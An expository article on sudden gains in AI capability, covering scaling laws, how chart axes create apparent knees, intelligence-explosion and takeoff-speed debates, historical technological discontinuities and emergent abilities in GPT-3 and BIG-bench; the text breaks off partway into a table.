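# Sudden Gains in AI Capability: Hockey-Stick Progress and Emergent Abilities

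## What counts as a sudden gain

A sudden gain in AI capability is an improvement that occurs over a short range of scale, training or time, after a longer one with little apparent change. Some writers argue that the field as a whole follows a hockey-stick curve, nearly flat and then steep. Others report that particular skills, such as adding three-digit numbers, are missing in small language models and appear abruptly in large ones. Whether either description is right depends a good deal on what one measures and how one plots it.

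### Language models, loss and scaling laws

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are words or pieces of words; *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports about 1.4 tokens per word in its collection of web text. The model computes these probabilities from its parameters, which are numbers that start out random. Training on a very large body of text adjusts the parameters so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probabilities. A random seed fixes the random choices in this process, including the starting values, so two runs that differ only in their seed produce somewhat different models.

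Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Kaplan and colleagues estimate it at about six operations per parameter for each training token, so a model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens needs roughly 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. "Scale" covers parameters, training data and training compute together.

Researchers judge the result by its loss and its benchmark scores. The loss is the average penalty for the probabilities that the model gave to the correct next tokens. The penalty for one token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, which is 0.69 if the model gave it one chance in two and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, such as the percentage answered correctly. A model that has only learned to continue text needs some hint of what the task is, such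 as a few-shot prompt. As *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes it, the prompt gives a few examples of inputs with their outputs before the real question, and the model completes the text without any change to its parameters.

Loss falls with scale in a very regular way. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the network design behind most current language models, with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. Where data was not the limit, the loss L followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

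L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N_c is a constant that depends on how the text is cut into tokens. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95. The exponent for training compute, when spent as efficiently as possible, was about 0.050. Ten times the compute therefore reduces the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

The formula cannot hold forever, because it sends the loss towards zero and no model can predict text perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a more general version as the basic scaling law, with a floor L∞ added: L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where C may stand for model size, data or compute. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) follows earlier work in interpreting the floor as the entropy of natural text, the uncertainty about the next token that would remain even for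 an ideal predictor. On logarithmic axes, the loss above the floor falls on a nearly straight line. A researcher who has trained several small models can extend that line to estimate the loss of a much larger one before training it.

The law predicts a larger model's loss, but not how well it will do on any particular task. Kaplan and colleagues themselves noted that a smooth fall in loss could hide what look like qualitative changes in capability, just as smooth economic growth doesn't reveal which technologies lie behind it. An average can rise smoothly even when each skill it measures appears suddenly. Suppose that each of 100 skills goes from complete failure to complete success at one exact model size, and that these sizes are evenly spread. The average score then climbs one percentage point at a time.

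*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that scores averaged over many domains follow smooth curves, while some individual tasks improve steadily, some level off and some get worse as models grow. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data and found that a straight line, after a suitable transformation, closely fit the relationship between loss and task performance in 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experimental setup could alter the trend completely. The other 61% are not necessarily sudden jumps, since a task on which models stop improving would also not fit the line.

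Loss and ability are still closely tied. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) points to evidence that models with the same training data and the same loss have matching capabilities, even when they differ in size or architecture. Loss is therefore a good way to tell which existing models will perform alike, but a much poorer way to predict results on a given test at a loss that no model has yet reached.

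### Three claims under one word

Some claims of sudden gains concern model size. Researchers train a family of models from small to large, then plot each finished model's score against its size. The gain is sudden if scores stay near chance through several sizes and then rise well above it. Wei and colleagues call this pattern an emergent ability.

Other claims concern a single training run, in which researchers test one model repeatedly as it trains. Its score on some task may stay flat for thousands of steps and then improve sharply.

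The remaining claims are about progress over calendar time. An analyst takes the best models available at each date, whoever made them, and tracks some overall measure of capability, such as the length of task they can complete. A sudden gain in this sense means that the trend is steeper after a certain date than before it.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. Suppose that every model in a family learns multiplication abruptly, about halfway through its training. All the finished models can multiply, so a chart of score against size shows no jump. A large model may also learn a skill gradually during training while its smaller relatives never learn it, which gives a jump across sizes but none within a run. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss within a run also follows a power law after an initial period, but this loss is again an average over many skills, so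 a smooth loss curve does not show whether the model learned any particular skill suddenly.

How quickly an ability improves over time depends partly on how fast developers add compute. Suppose an ability rises from 10% to 90% over a tenfold increase in training compute. If the compute behind the best models grows tenfold a year, the rise takes one year, but if it doubles each year, the rise takes more than three. Progress in the best models can also speed up without a sudden jump in any ability. If developers start increasing their spending faster or find a better training method, the best models will improve faster than before, even if every ability improves smoothly with scale.

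Sharpness is also separate from unpredictability, though the idea of an emergent ability combines the two. Sharpness depends only on how much scale, training or time the rise takes up, while unpredictability depends on what a forecaster knew beforehand. Water freezes abruptly, for example, but at a known temperature. *Small-Scale Experiments* lists tasks with U-shaped scaling, where performance falls and then rises as models get larger. Such a change can be gradual throughout and still mislead anyone who extrapolates from the small models, because the early trend points the wrong way.

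### Curves and their axes

Many claims of sudden progress over time rely on the shape of an exponential curve. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who forecast a "singularity" of runaway technological change, wrote that exponential growth starts almost unnoticed but "beyond the knee of the curve it turns explosive and profoundly transformative." A blog post, *singularity is near* (2005), argued that exponential curves have no knees. Plotting the curve at a different scale moves the apparent knee, which always appears near the right-hand edge and so always seems recent.

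The objection is correct, as a small calculation shows. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every 7 months reaches 4,096 after 84 months, or 12 doublings. Fourteen months before the end it stood at 1,024, so three quarters of its final height came in the last 14 months, and most people looking at the chart would put the bend about there. If the chart stops at month 42 instead, the quantity reaches 64, up from 16 fourteen months earlier, so three quarters of the height again came in the last 14 months. The same holds for any end date, because the quantity always quadruples in 14 months.

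The illusion disappears on a logarithmic vertical axis, where each doubling takes up the same height and the exponential becomes a straight line. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, makes the same point against Kurzweil. He allows a looser definition of "knee", the moment when a growing quantity begins to have serious effects on society, but calls it subjective. It is reasonable to ask when that moment comes, but the answer depends on society as well as on the curve.

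A logarithmic axis can also make steady growth look sudden. Suppose that a score rises in direct proportion to training compute: 0.05% at 10^21 FLOP, 0.5% at 10^22, 5% at 10^23 and 50% at 10^24. On ordinary axes this is a straight line. On a logarithmic horizontal axis, which Wei and colleagues use in their charts, the line stays near the bottom for most of its length and then rises steeply. This effect alone does not explain the jumps they report, and the axis is a natural choice when developers multiply their compute from one model to the next. But a gain that looks sudden on such a chart is sudden in terms of multiples of compute, and may still take an enormous amount of additional compute.

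Growth that looks explosive on an ordinary chart may not be exponential at all. The table follows four quantities, each starting at 1.

| Curve | Month 42 | Month 70 | Month 84 | Month 98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 7 months | 64 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| Broken trend, doubling every 3.5 months after month 42 | 64 | 16,384 | 262,144 | 4,194,304 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 4,096 | 63 | 819 | 2,048 | 3,277 |
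| Hyperbola that diverges at month 98 | 1.75 | 3.5 | 7 | infinite |

The broken trend has a real breakpoint at month 42. On a logarithmic axis, it appears as a corner where two straight lines meet. On an ordinary chart that runs to month 84, the corner is too low to see, at about 0.02% of the full height. An ordinary chart therefore hides this breakpoint, and it also makes the exponential look as if it has a knee when it doesn't.

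The S-curve in the table is a logistic curve, X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀))), where M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and a the steepness. Its growth rate is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come. At month 42 it differs from the exponential by less than 2%. Modis considers the two curves plainly different once the gap reaches 15%, which he calculates happens when the S-curve is about 13% of the way to its ceiling. By this calculation, a trend that still fits an exponential has a ceiling at least about seven times higher than its present level, but the ceiling may be far higher than that. Modis infers that Kurzweil's trends had only about another factor of ten to go because he also assumes that a process less than a tenth complete cannot yet have a serious impact on society.

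Forecasters have often predicted that a trend would flatten sooner than it did. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives two examples. Year after year, official projections showed growth in solar power levelling off, but it continued. In early 2026, a Wharton team fitted a flattening curve to data on AI capabilities shortly before a new model departed from it. When nobody understands what causes a trend, the essay suggests assuming by default that it will last about as long again as it already has. If the era of scaling began in 2019, that gives about seven more years, with a 22% chance that the trend ends within two. The percentage depends on an assumed probability distribution, and the essay's author admits to not knowing what that distribution would mean for AI.

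A hyperbola is more extreme than any exponential because it becomes infinite at a finite date. Its formula is K / (t₀ − t), where t₀ is that date. Each doubling takes half the remaining time, so the hyperbola in the table doubles at months 49, 73.5 and 85.75. On a logarithmic axis it curves upwards throughout. At month 84, fourteen months before it diverges, it is still by far the lowest of the four curves, so slow growth to date is weak evidence against this shape. Feedback can produce a hyperbola when the growth rate itself rises faster as the quantity gets larger.

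The best-known hyperbolic forecast was of world population. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to 24 population estimates spanning two millennia, and the curve rose to infinity in late 2026. Population was then doubling about every 30 years. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, on their curve, the doubling time would shrink to five years by 2016 and six months by late 2025. The population biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day, November 13, was von Foerster's birthday and a joke. The fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

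The day passed with no such explosion. World population was about 8.3 billion, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). Growth had peaked in the 1960s, just as the forecast came out, and birth rates then fell. In Shendruk's comparison, the formula still stayed close to the real numbers until the 1990s. Modis found that an S-curve fits the population figures from 1900 to 2009 very well. The hyperbola had fit two thousand years of data, but those data did not show that the feedback behind it was about to weaken.

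## 1965 to 2021: arguments that slow progress would turn fast

Long before large language models existed, several writers argued that AI would improve slowly for years and then very fast. Some pointed to feedback, because AI that helps with AI research speeds up its own improvement. Others pointed to thresholds, because a system may be nearly useless until it gains one missing component and highly capable as soon as it does.

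### Good and Yudkowsky on feedback

The statistician I. J. Good published the feedback argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He also wrote that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

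The weak point is the word "better", because each machine could design a better successor and capability could still level off. If the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on, no machine is ever more than about 21% better than the first.

For Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the main question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) is how much more ability a system gains by using its ability to improve itself. He begins with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on how many new neutrons each neutron produced, on average, by splitting uranium atoms. If that number is below one, the reaction dies out. In Fermi's reactor it was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came from the later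 breakdown of fission products. If the immediately released neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The example separates the return on each cycle from the time a cycle takes, and both matter below, though Yudkowsky doesn't offer it as evidence about AI.

Yudkowsky sketches three possible outcomes and defends the third. In a "fizzle", each equal step in ability takes far more work than the one before, so self-improvement soon stalls. In a "combustion", AI behaves like the world economy, which has reinvested its gains for decades and grown at a roughly steady exponential rate, and AI raises that rate only gradually. In an "explosion", an AI rewrites its own software or acquires more computers, and it reinvests each gain without waiting for anyone to build a new chip factory.

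Much of his case rests on human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as one might expect if each gain in intelligence were much harder than the last. Evolution worked by mutation and selection, without foresight, and he expects deliberate designers to do better. Human scientists have also never been able to use their discoveries to make their own brains larger or faster, but an AI could.

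This evidence is thin, because three species give only two intervals, and Yudkowsky calls the comparison "incredibly oversimplified". Other facts on his list suggest the opposite. For example, the number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, yet he doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He concludes that no single law of returns covers all the cases.

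### The simplest feedback model

Yudkowsky had explained the mathematical idea in 2008, in the blog post *Sustained Strong Recursion*. A bond pays the same interest every year, so its owner's total earnings rise in a straight line. If the owner spends the interest on more bonds, the earnings grow exponentially. He generalized this by taking a process that follows some function of time, y = F(t), and making its speed depend on its own output, dy/dt = F(y). In the discussion of the post, he added that "most AIs won't hockey-stick". If the original function is flat or bounded, feeding it back into itself achieves nothing, which is why a compiler that optimizes its own code doesn't take off.

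Economists and AI forecasters usually write the feedback as a power law, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains:

dA/dt = kA^p

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, A is AI capability, k is a constant, and p measures how strongly capability feeds back into progress. Doubling A multiplies the speed of improvement by 2^p. The percentage growth rate is kA^(p−1), so as A rises, this rate falls if p is below 1, stays the same if p equals 1, and rises if p is above 1.

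Dividing both sides by A^p and integrating from a starting value A0 gives, for any p other than 1:

A^(1−p) = A0^(1−p) + (1−p)kt

With p below 1, the right-hand side rises steadily and A grows as a power of time. For p = 0.5 it grows with the square of time, which is faster than a straight line but slower than any exponential. With p = 1 the equation has a different solution, the exponential A0·e^(kt). With p above 1, the factor (1−p) is negative, so the right-hand side falls and reaches zero at

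t = 1 / (k(p−1)A0^(p−1))

A is now the right-hand side raised to a negative power, so it becomes infinite at that moment. For p = 2, the curve is a hyperbola, very close in form to the one von Foerster fitted to world population.

Suppose A0 = 1 and k = 0.1 per year, so that capability starts out growing at 10% a year whatever p is. For p = 1.5, the formula gives 1/(0.1 × 0.5), or 20 years.

| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
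|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

After five years the highest curve is only 14% above the lowest, so an analyst with noisy data could hardly tell which one AI was following.

The infinity depends entirely on the assumption that p stays above 1 however large A becomes. Suppose p is 1.5 until year 15, when A is 16, and then drops to 0.5, with k adjusted so that the speed of improvement doesn't jump at the changeover. In year 20, A is then 64 rather than infinite. Even with perfect data from the first 15 years, nobody could tell which of the two would happen.

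Growth economics offers one account of where p comes from. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* starts from a standard equation in which L is the amount of research labour:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant for productivity. The exponent λ, at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β, above zero, allows for ideas becoming harder to find. If the number of human researchers is fixed, the exponent on A is 1−β, which is below 1. If AI does the research, and A measures how efficiently it turns computing power into work, then L is the available computing power multiplied by A, and the exponent on A becomes 1+λ−β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, automating the research raises the exponent p from 0.6 to 1.2. This growth diverges only if λ is larger than β. Researchers began to estimate λ and β for AI software only later.

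The length of each cycle also matters. Yudkowsky's example is Moore's law, the historical trend of steady doubling in computing. Suppose human engineers double computing speed every 18 months, then become programs running on those computers. The next doubling takes 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and the total approaches 36 months. In the continuous model this is the case p = 2, because faster computers do more research per month and each unit of research adds a fixed percentage to their speed. The formula gives 26 months, since every small gain speeds up research immediately, not only after a full doubling. Yudkowsky calls this extrapolation naive, and expects better algorithms to matter more than faster chips.

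Either way, the result requires cycle times that shrink towards zero. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that with a minimum cycle time, growth can't reach infinity in a finite time, however much each cycle adds. If no generation of chips can take less than a month, the doubling time in the example above reaches that limit after about 35 months and stays there. Growth is then exponential but still fast, with speed increasing by a factor of 4,096 a year.

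### Hanson: thousands of small insights

The economist Robin Hanson disputed much of this in a blog debate with Yudkowsky in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that develops tools for improving its own tools and keeps the results to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

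Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team was skilled, had the right idea decades early and used its own tools, but those tools did not make it radically productive, even at improving them. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that useful tools need "thousands of small insights", which a large community of builders and users accumulates over time, and that a small team of AIs would face the same problem. He also expected competitors to copy one another, since information had leaked far more during the spread of farming and industry than in earlier transitions.

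Yudkowsky replied in *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive* that the team's tools helped with part of the work but did not improve the researchers' brains. Arithmetic supports him, since a tool that speeds up only a fifth of a job can make the whole job at most 25% faster. Engelbart's failure is therefore good evidence about partial automation but weak evidence about AI that can do all of the research. Hanson's point about many contributors still applies while AI does only part of the work.

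Hanson also predicted hockey-stick growth, for the world economy as a whole. He counted perhaps four earlier occasions when something began to grow much faster: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. From these he inferred that the next transition would take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to every month. The two men disagreed mainly about how this would come about and whether one project could leave everyone else behind.

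Yudkowsky objected that the choice of cases determines the result of such comparisons. Ray Kurzweil had chosen Moore's law and got a different forecast. Four transitions are certainly too few to support a figure as exact as a doubling time of a week to a month. But Yudkowsky conceded that his own model gave only vague qualitative predictions, so neither man had a forecast that anyone could check soon.

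### Chimpanzees and missing components

A threshold could produce a sudden gain without any feedback. Suppose a job requires ten abilities and fails completely if one is missing. A system with nine is useless on its own, and adding the tenth makes the other nine useful. Steady work on the components would then lead to a jump in what the system can do.

The usual example is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* summarizes the argument that humans became much more capable within a few million years after the two lineages split, which was very fast by the standards of earlier evolution. Human brains have roughly four times the volume of chimpanzee brains, and only humans have been to the Moon. Yudkowsky attributes most of the gap to better mental "algorithms" rather than brain size. He reasons that if making an early hominid's brain four times larger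 had been enough, evolution would probably have done it much sooner.

He sets out another explanation at length. Humans are numerous and have language, so each generation can build on what the last one learned. A lone human without that inheritance could not discover and harness electricity either. On this view, the great step was gaining the ability to accumulate knowledge, and because humans have already taken it, an AI cannot gain as much by taking it again.

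Yudkowsky answers that people may be only slightly past the threshold. They cannot copy a complete skill from one brain to another or make a thousand copies of Einstein, but software might be able to do the equivalent. The printing press also brought large gains long after the invention of writing, which is hard to explain if speech or writing had already provided nearly all the benefit. He accepts that historical growth records can hardly settle the question. The chimpanzee example is also a single event, and nobody knows how many other lineages gained a new mental ability without a dramatic result.

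### Christiano's "slow" takeoff

The AI researcher Paul Christiano revived the gradual view in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent system before anybody builds that system. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, and would bring almost as much growth and military power as the better one.

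His reply to the chimpanzee argument is that chimpanzees did not survive by doing science or inventing technology, so evolution never favoured those abilities for their own sake. When conditions changed and began to reward them in human ancestors, many easy improvements were still available, and progress was fast. AI developers want useful systems all along, so they should find the easy improvements on the way, and an AI at the "chimpanzee" stage should be worth far more to an employer than a chimpanzee is.

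Christiano's reply is persuasive if developers can recognise the abilities that matter and train for them. If they instead train for something easier to measure, and do not know what is missing, they are in much the same position as evolution, and a simple change could still bring a large jump. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, which criticises the reply, calls the arguments on both sides speculative and reports only a small shift towards expecting a very fast takeoff. People can also supply an ability that a system lacks. A system with nine of the ten abilities needed for a job is useless alone but valuable to a colleague who has the tenth, so its economic value rises more smoothly than its ability to work unaided.

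"Takeoff" in this debate means the transition from AI with little influence on the world to AI with overwhelming influence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Anyone could check this definition against economic statistics, and AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, used it in its work on historical precedents.

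Even a slow takeoff in this sense would be extremely fast by ordinary standards. Doubling in four years means growing by 19% a year, while world output was growing by less than 5% a year when Yudkowsky wrote, doubling about every 15 years. Christiano says in *Arguments about fast takeoff* that the disagreement is mostly about the period before powerful AI exists. He expects weaker systems to have transformed the world by then, and his opponents don't. He still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

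### Why "slow" still gives a hockey stick

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can substitute perfectly for people, so world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The table assumes that human output grows by 3% a year and is 100 in the year when AI output catches up with it.

| Years from parity | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth over the year before |
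|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 89 | 1 | 90 | – |
| −3 | 92 | 4 | 95 | 6% |
| −2 | 94 | 11 | 105 | 11% |
| −1 | 97 | 33 | 130 | 24% |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 53% |
| 1 | 103 | 300 | 403 | 102% |

Total output more than doubles in the four years before parity and doubles again in the year after it, so this narrowly counts as a slow takeoff. Four years before parity, AI accounts for about 1% of the total and would barely show up in economic statistics.

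On a logarithmic axis, human output and AI output are both straight lines, but their sum bends around the time AI becomes a large share of the total. Annual growth in the total rises from 6% to 102% within five years, so this bend is real, unlike the supposed knee of a single exponential. A small sector growing much faster than a large one is enough to produce it, without any threshold or feedback.

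If AI output grew well over threefold a year, the first one-year doubling would begin before any four-year doubling was complete. The takeoff would then be "fast" by Christiano's definition, even though growth was just as smooth. His test therefore measures speed, not whether AI abilities improve in jumps. A takeoff could also count as fast if businesses were slow to adopt weaker systems, because much stronger ones might then arrive before world output had doubled.

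Tom Davidson avoided that last difficulty in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He based his measure of takeoff on what AI could readily do, whether or not anyone used it. He measured the time from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. His model uses "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing with the quality of the algorithms. Davidson estimated how much more effective compute AI would need to automate all the tasks than to automate 20% of them, and then how quickly developers could supply it.

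If the gap were 10,000-fold and effective compute grew tenfold a year, for example, takeoff would last four years. In the model it is shorter, because AI does more and more of the research along the way. The essay *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* gives Davidson's central result as about three years from 20% to 100%, with superhuman AI within another year. Davidson himself gave a probability of about 25% to a takeoff of less than a year and about 20% to one of more than ten years. The size of the gap was largely a matter of judgement, because nobody had observed AI at either end of it.

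### How often past technologies jumped

Both sides appealed to history, and AI Impacts investigated how often technologies had made sudden jumps. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports on 37 technological trends. The researchers extrapolated each trend linearly or exponentially from its past data and measured any jump as the number of years the old trend would have needed to make the same progress. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and one invention raised it by 250, the jump is 125 years. On a trend that doubled every 10 years, an eightfold improvement is a jump of 30 years.

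AI Impacts found ten events that clearly contributed more than a century of progress at once. One was the first nuclear weapons, measured by explosive energy per unit of weight. Five more events were clear jumps of between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 departed from the extrapolated trend by at least ten years, but the earlier trend was too uncertain for the researchers to call the jump robust. *A prior for technological discontinuities* notes that AI Impacts reports at least one large, robust jump in 32% of the trends. That is 12 of the 37, so some of the ten events must have affected more than one trend.

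This 32% is not a sound estimate of the chance of a jump in AI, because the researchers looked for technologies that might have jumped. AI Impacts (2019) warns that its cases are probably "heavily skewed" towards large discontinuities. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately counted 12 "big" jumps among 50 technologies. Its author supposes, for comparison, that a third of those would pass the stricter test, which gives a rate of 8%. Both rates cover the whole recorded history of a technology, so the chance in any given decade is lower.

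AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* treats the historical rate of large jumps in technology as a starting point, to be revised with evidence about AI itself. On that reading, large jumps are uncommon but far from unheard of, so a claim that AI will make one is not absurd but needs specific evidence. The study is more relevant to thresholds than to feedback because it counts single events that put a technology far ahead of its trend. Feedback of the kind Good described could carry AI just as far through a series of steps, each only a little larger or quicker than the last.

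## 2020 to 2022: abilities that appeared only in large models

Yudkowsky, Hanson and Good argued about machines that nobody had built. By 2020, researchers could look for thresholds by comparing language models that differed mainly in size. They found some on unexpected tasks, beginning with school arithmetic.

### GPT-3 and addition

OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a set of eight language models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Each was trained on 300 billion tokens. The researchers wrote ten arithmetic tests, including addition and subtraction of two- to five-digit numbers. Each test had 2,000 random problems in plain English, such as "What is 48 plus 76?", and an answer counted only if it was exactly right. In the few-shot version, the prompt began with 50 solved problems.

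The largest model solved every two-digit addition problem, 80% of the three-digit ones, about a quarter of the four-digit ones and a tenth of the five-digit ones. The second largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved about half of the two-digit problems and fewer than 10% of every other kind. The table gives few-shot scores for two-digit addition and, for contrast, 374 analogy questions from an American college entrance exam, where guessing gives 20%.

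| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Two-digit addition | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.3 × 10^20 | 2.0% | 30.5% |
| 350 million | 6.4 × 10^20 | 4.1% | 40.4% |
| 760 million | 1.4 × 10^21 | 3.5% | 42.8% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.4 × 10^21 | 4.5% | 40.6% |
| 2.7 billion | 4.8 × 10^21 | 8.9% | 48.4% |
| 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 11.9% | 51.9% |
| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 | 55.5% | 53.5% |
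| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 100% | 65.2% |

The analogy scores rise gradually, while the addition scores stay nearly flat for six models and then rise sharply. But the models are unevenly spaced in compute. The last step multiplies compute by almost 14, while each earlier step multiplies it by less than three.

To check whether the largest model had memorized the answers, the researchers searched the training data for their three-digit problems. They found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The model's mistakes, such as failing to carry a one, also looked like failed calculation. However, the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) cites evidence that models do much better at arithmetic when the numbers are common in text. Both findings can be true if the model learned a procedure that works best on familiar numbers.

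Later in 2020, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* measured the loss on the correct answer instead of the share of answers that were right. For arithmetic, this loss improved smoothly with model size. It also improved smoothly when the researchers asked GPT-3 models for the first and second presidents of the United States, but the models still went through recognizable phases. The smallest gave almost no probability to the right names. Larger ones favoured George Washington for both questions, and only the largest distinguished between the two.

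### Predictable on average, surprising in detail

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic argued from such results that, in general, a developer can predict a larger model's loss very well but cannot predict which specific things the model will be able to do. They compared any one task, a tiny part of everything a model can write, to a single day's weather, which is much harder to forecast than a season's average.

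Ganguli and colleagues' main example was three-digit addition in GPT-3. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter model was right 8% of the time and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%. They called the resulting chart a "hockey stick". Its horizontal axis is model size rather than time, so the chart does not show how fast AI improved.

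They gave two more examples. DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters all scored under 30% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 school and professional subjects on which guessing gives 25%. The version with 280 billion parameters scored 60%. In a family of Google models that write short programs, the share of programs that solved the problem rose very little as the parameter count grew a hundredfold to 68 billion, then rose from 6% to 13% when the count doubled to 138 billion. This example is weaker than the others because the smaller model could already do the task some of the time.

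Ganguli and colleagues were concerned about the combination of predictable loss and unpredictable abilities. Predictable loss makes a bigger model a safer investment, so companies build it before anyone knows what it will be able to do.

### BIG-bench and a way to measure jumps

Three examples do not show how common such jumps are. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that researchers around the world contributed in 2022, made it possible to look at many tasks at once. Its organizers proposed two measures of the shape of a scaling curve, and Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, restate both. Let y₁, y₂, …, yₙ be the scores of a family of models, from smallest to largest. The overall improvement I is the best score minus the worst, with a minus sign if the worst score belongs to the larger of the two models. Then:

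linearity = I / √(mean of (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²)

breakthroughness = I / √(median of (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²)

Linearity and breakthroughness both divide the total gain by the size of a typical step between neighbouring models. They differ only in that linearity calculates the typical step from the mean of the squared steps, and breakthroughness from the median. One huge step raises the mean a great deal but hardly affects the median, so a curve that is flat apart from one jump has low linearity and high breakthroughness.

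In the GPT-3 scores above, for example, accuracy on two-digit addition rises by 98 points in total, in seven steps of 2.1, −0.6, 1.0, 4.4, 3.0, 43.6 and 44.5. The median of the squared steps is 9, and its square root is 3, so breakthroughness is 98/3, or about 33. The square root of the mean squared step is about 24, so linearity is 98/24, or about 4.1. For the analogies, breakthroughness is 9.9 and linearity is 5.1. Eight models that improved by the same amount at each step would score 7 on both measures.

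Neither formula accounts for how far apart the models are in size. If a score rose by 10 points with every doubling of parameters, it would rise by 37 points between 13 and 175 billion, about four times the gain from one doubling, with no jump in the underlying curve. Breakthroughness is also unstable when small models' scores barely differ, because the denominator is close to zero and a little noise changes the result a lot. The measures are best for picking out curves to examine more closely. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) used them to choose 12 linear and 6 breakthrough tasks for a study of Meta's OPT models.

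### The definition of an emergent ability

The idea behind the name "emergent abilities" is older than language models. In his 1972 essay "More Is Different", the physicist Philip Anderson argued that large collections of simple parts can behave in ways nobody would expect from the parts alone. Uranium, for example, sustains a chain reaction only when enough of it is packed closely together. Steinhardt (2021), in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, applied the idea to AI and warned that machine-learning systems can quickly come to look very different.

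Wei and colleagues defined emergence in general as a qualitative change in behaviour that results from a quantitative change, a definition they adapted from a later essay by Steinhardt. For language models, they narrowed the term to abilities that small models lack and larger ones have, and they inferred that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the small models. They also called the appearance of such an ability a phase transition, a term from physics that later drew objections.

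*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* took most of its evidence from results that other groups had already published. It plotted performance on eight few-shot tasks for five model families: GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. The table shows which model first scored above chance on each task. For some rows, the model comes from a longer list that the lead author, Wei, compiled later, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*.

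| Task | First model above chance | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
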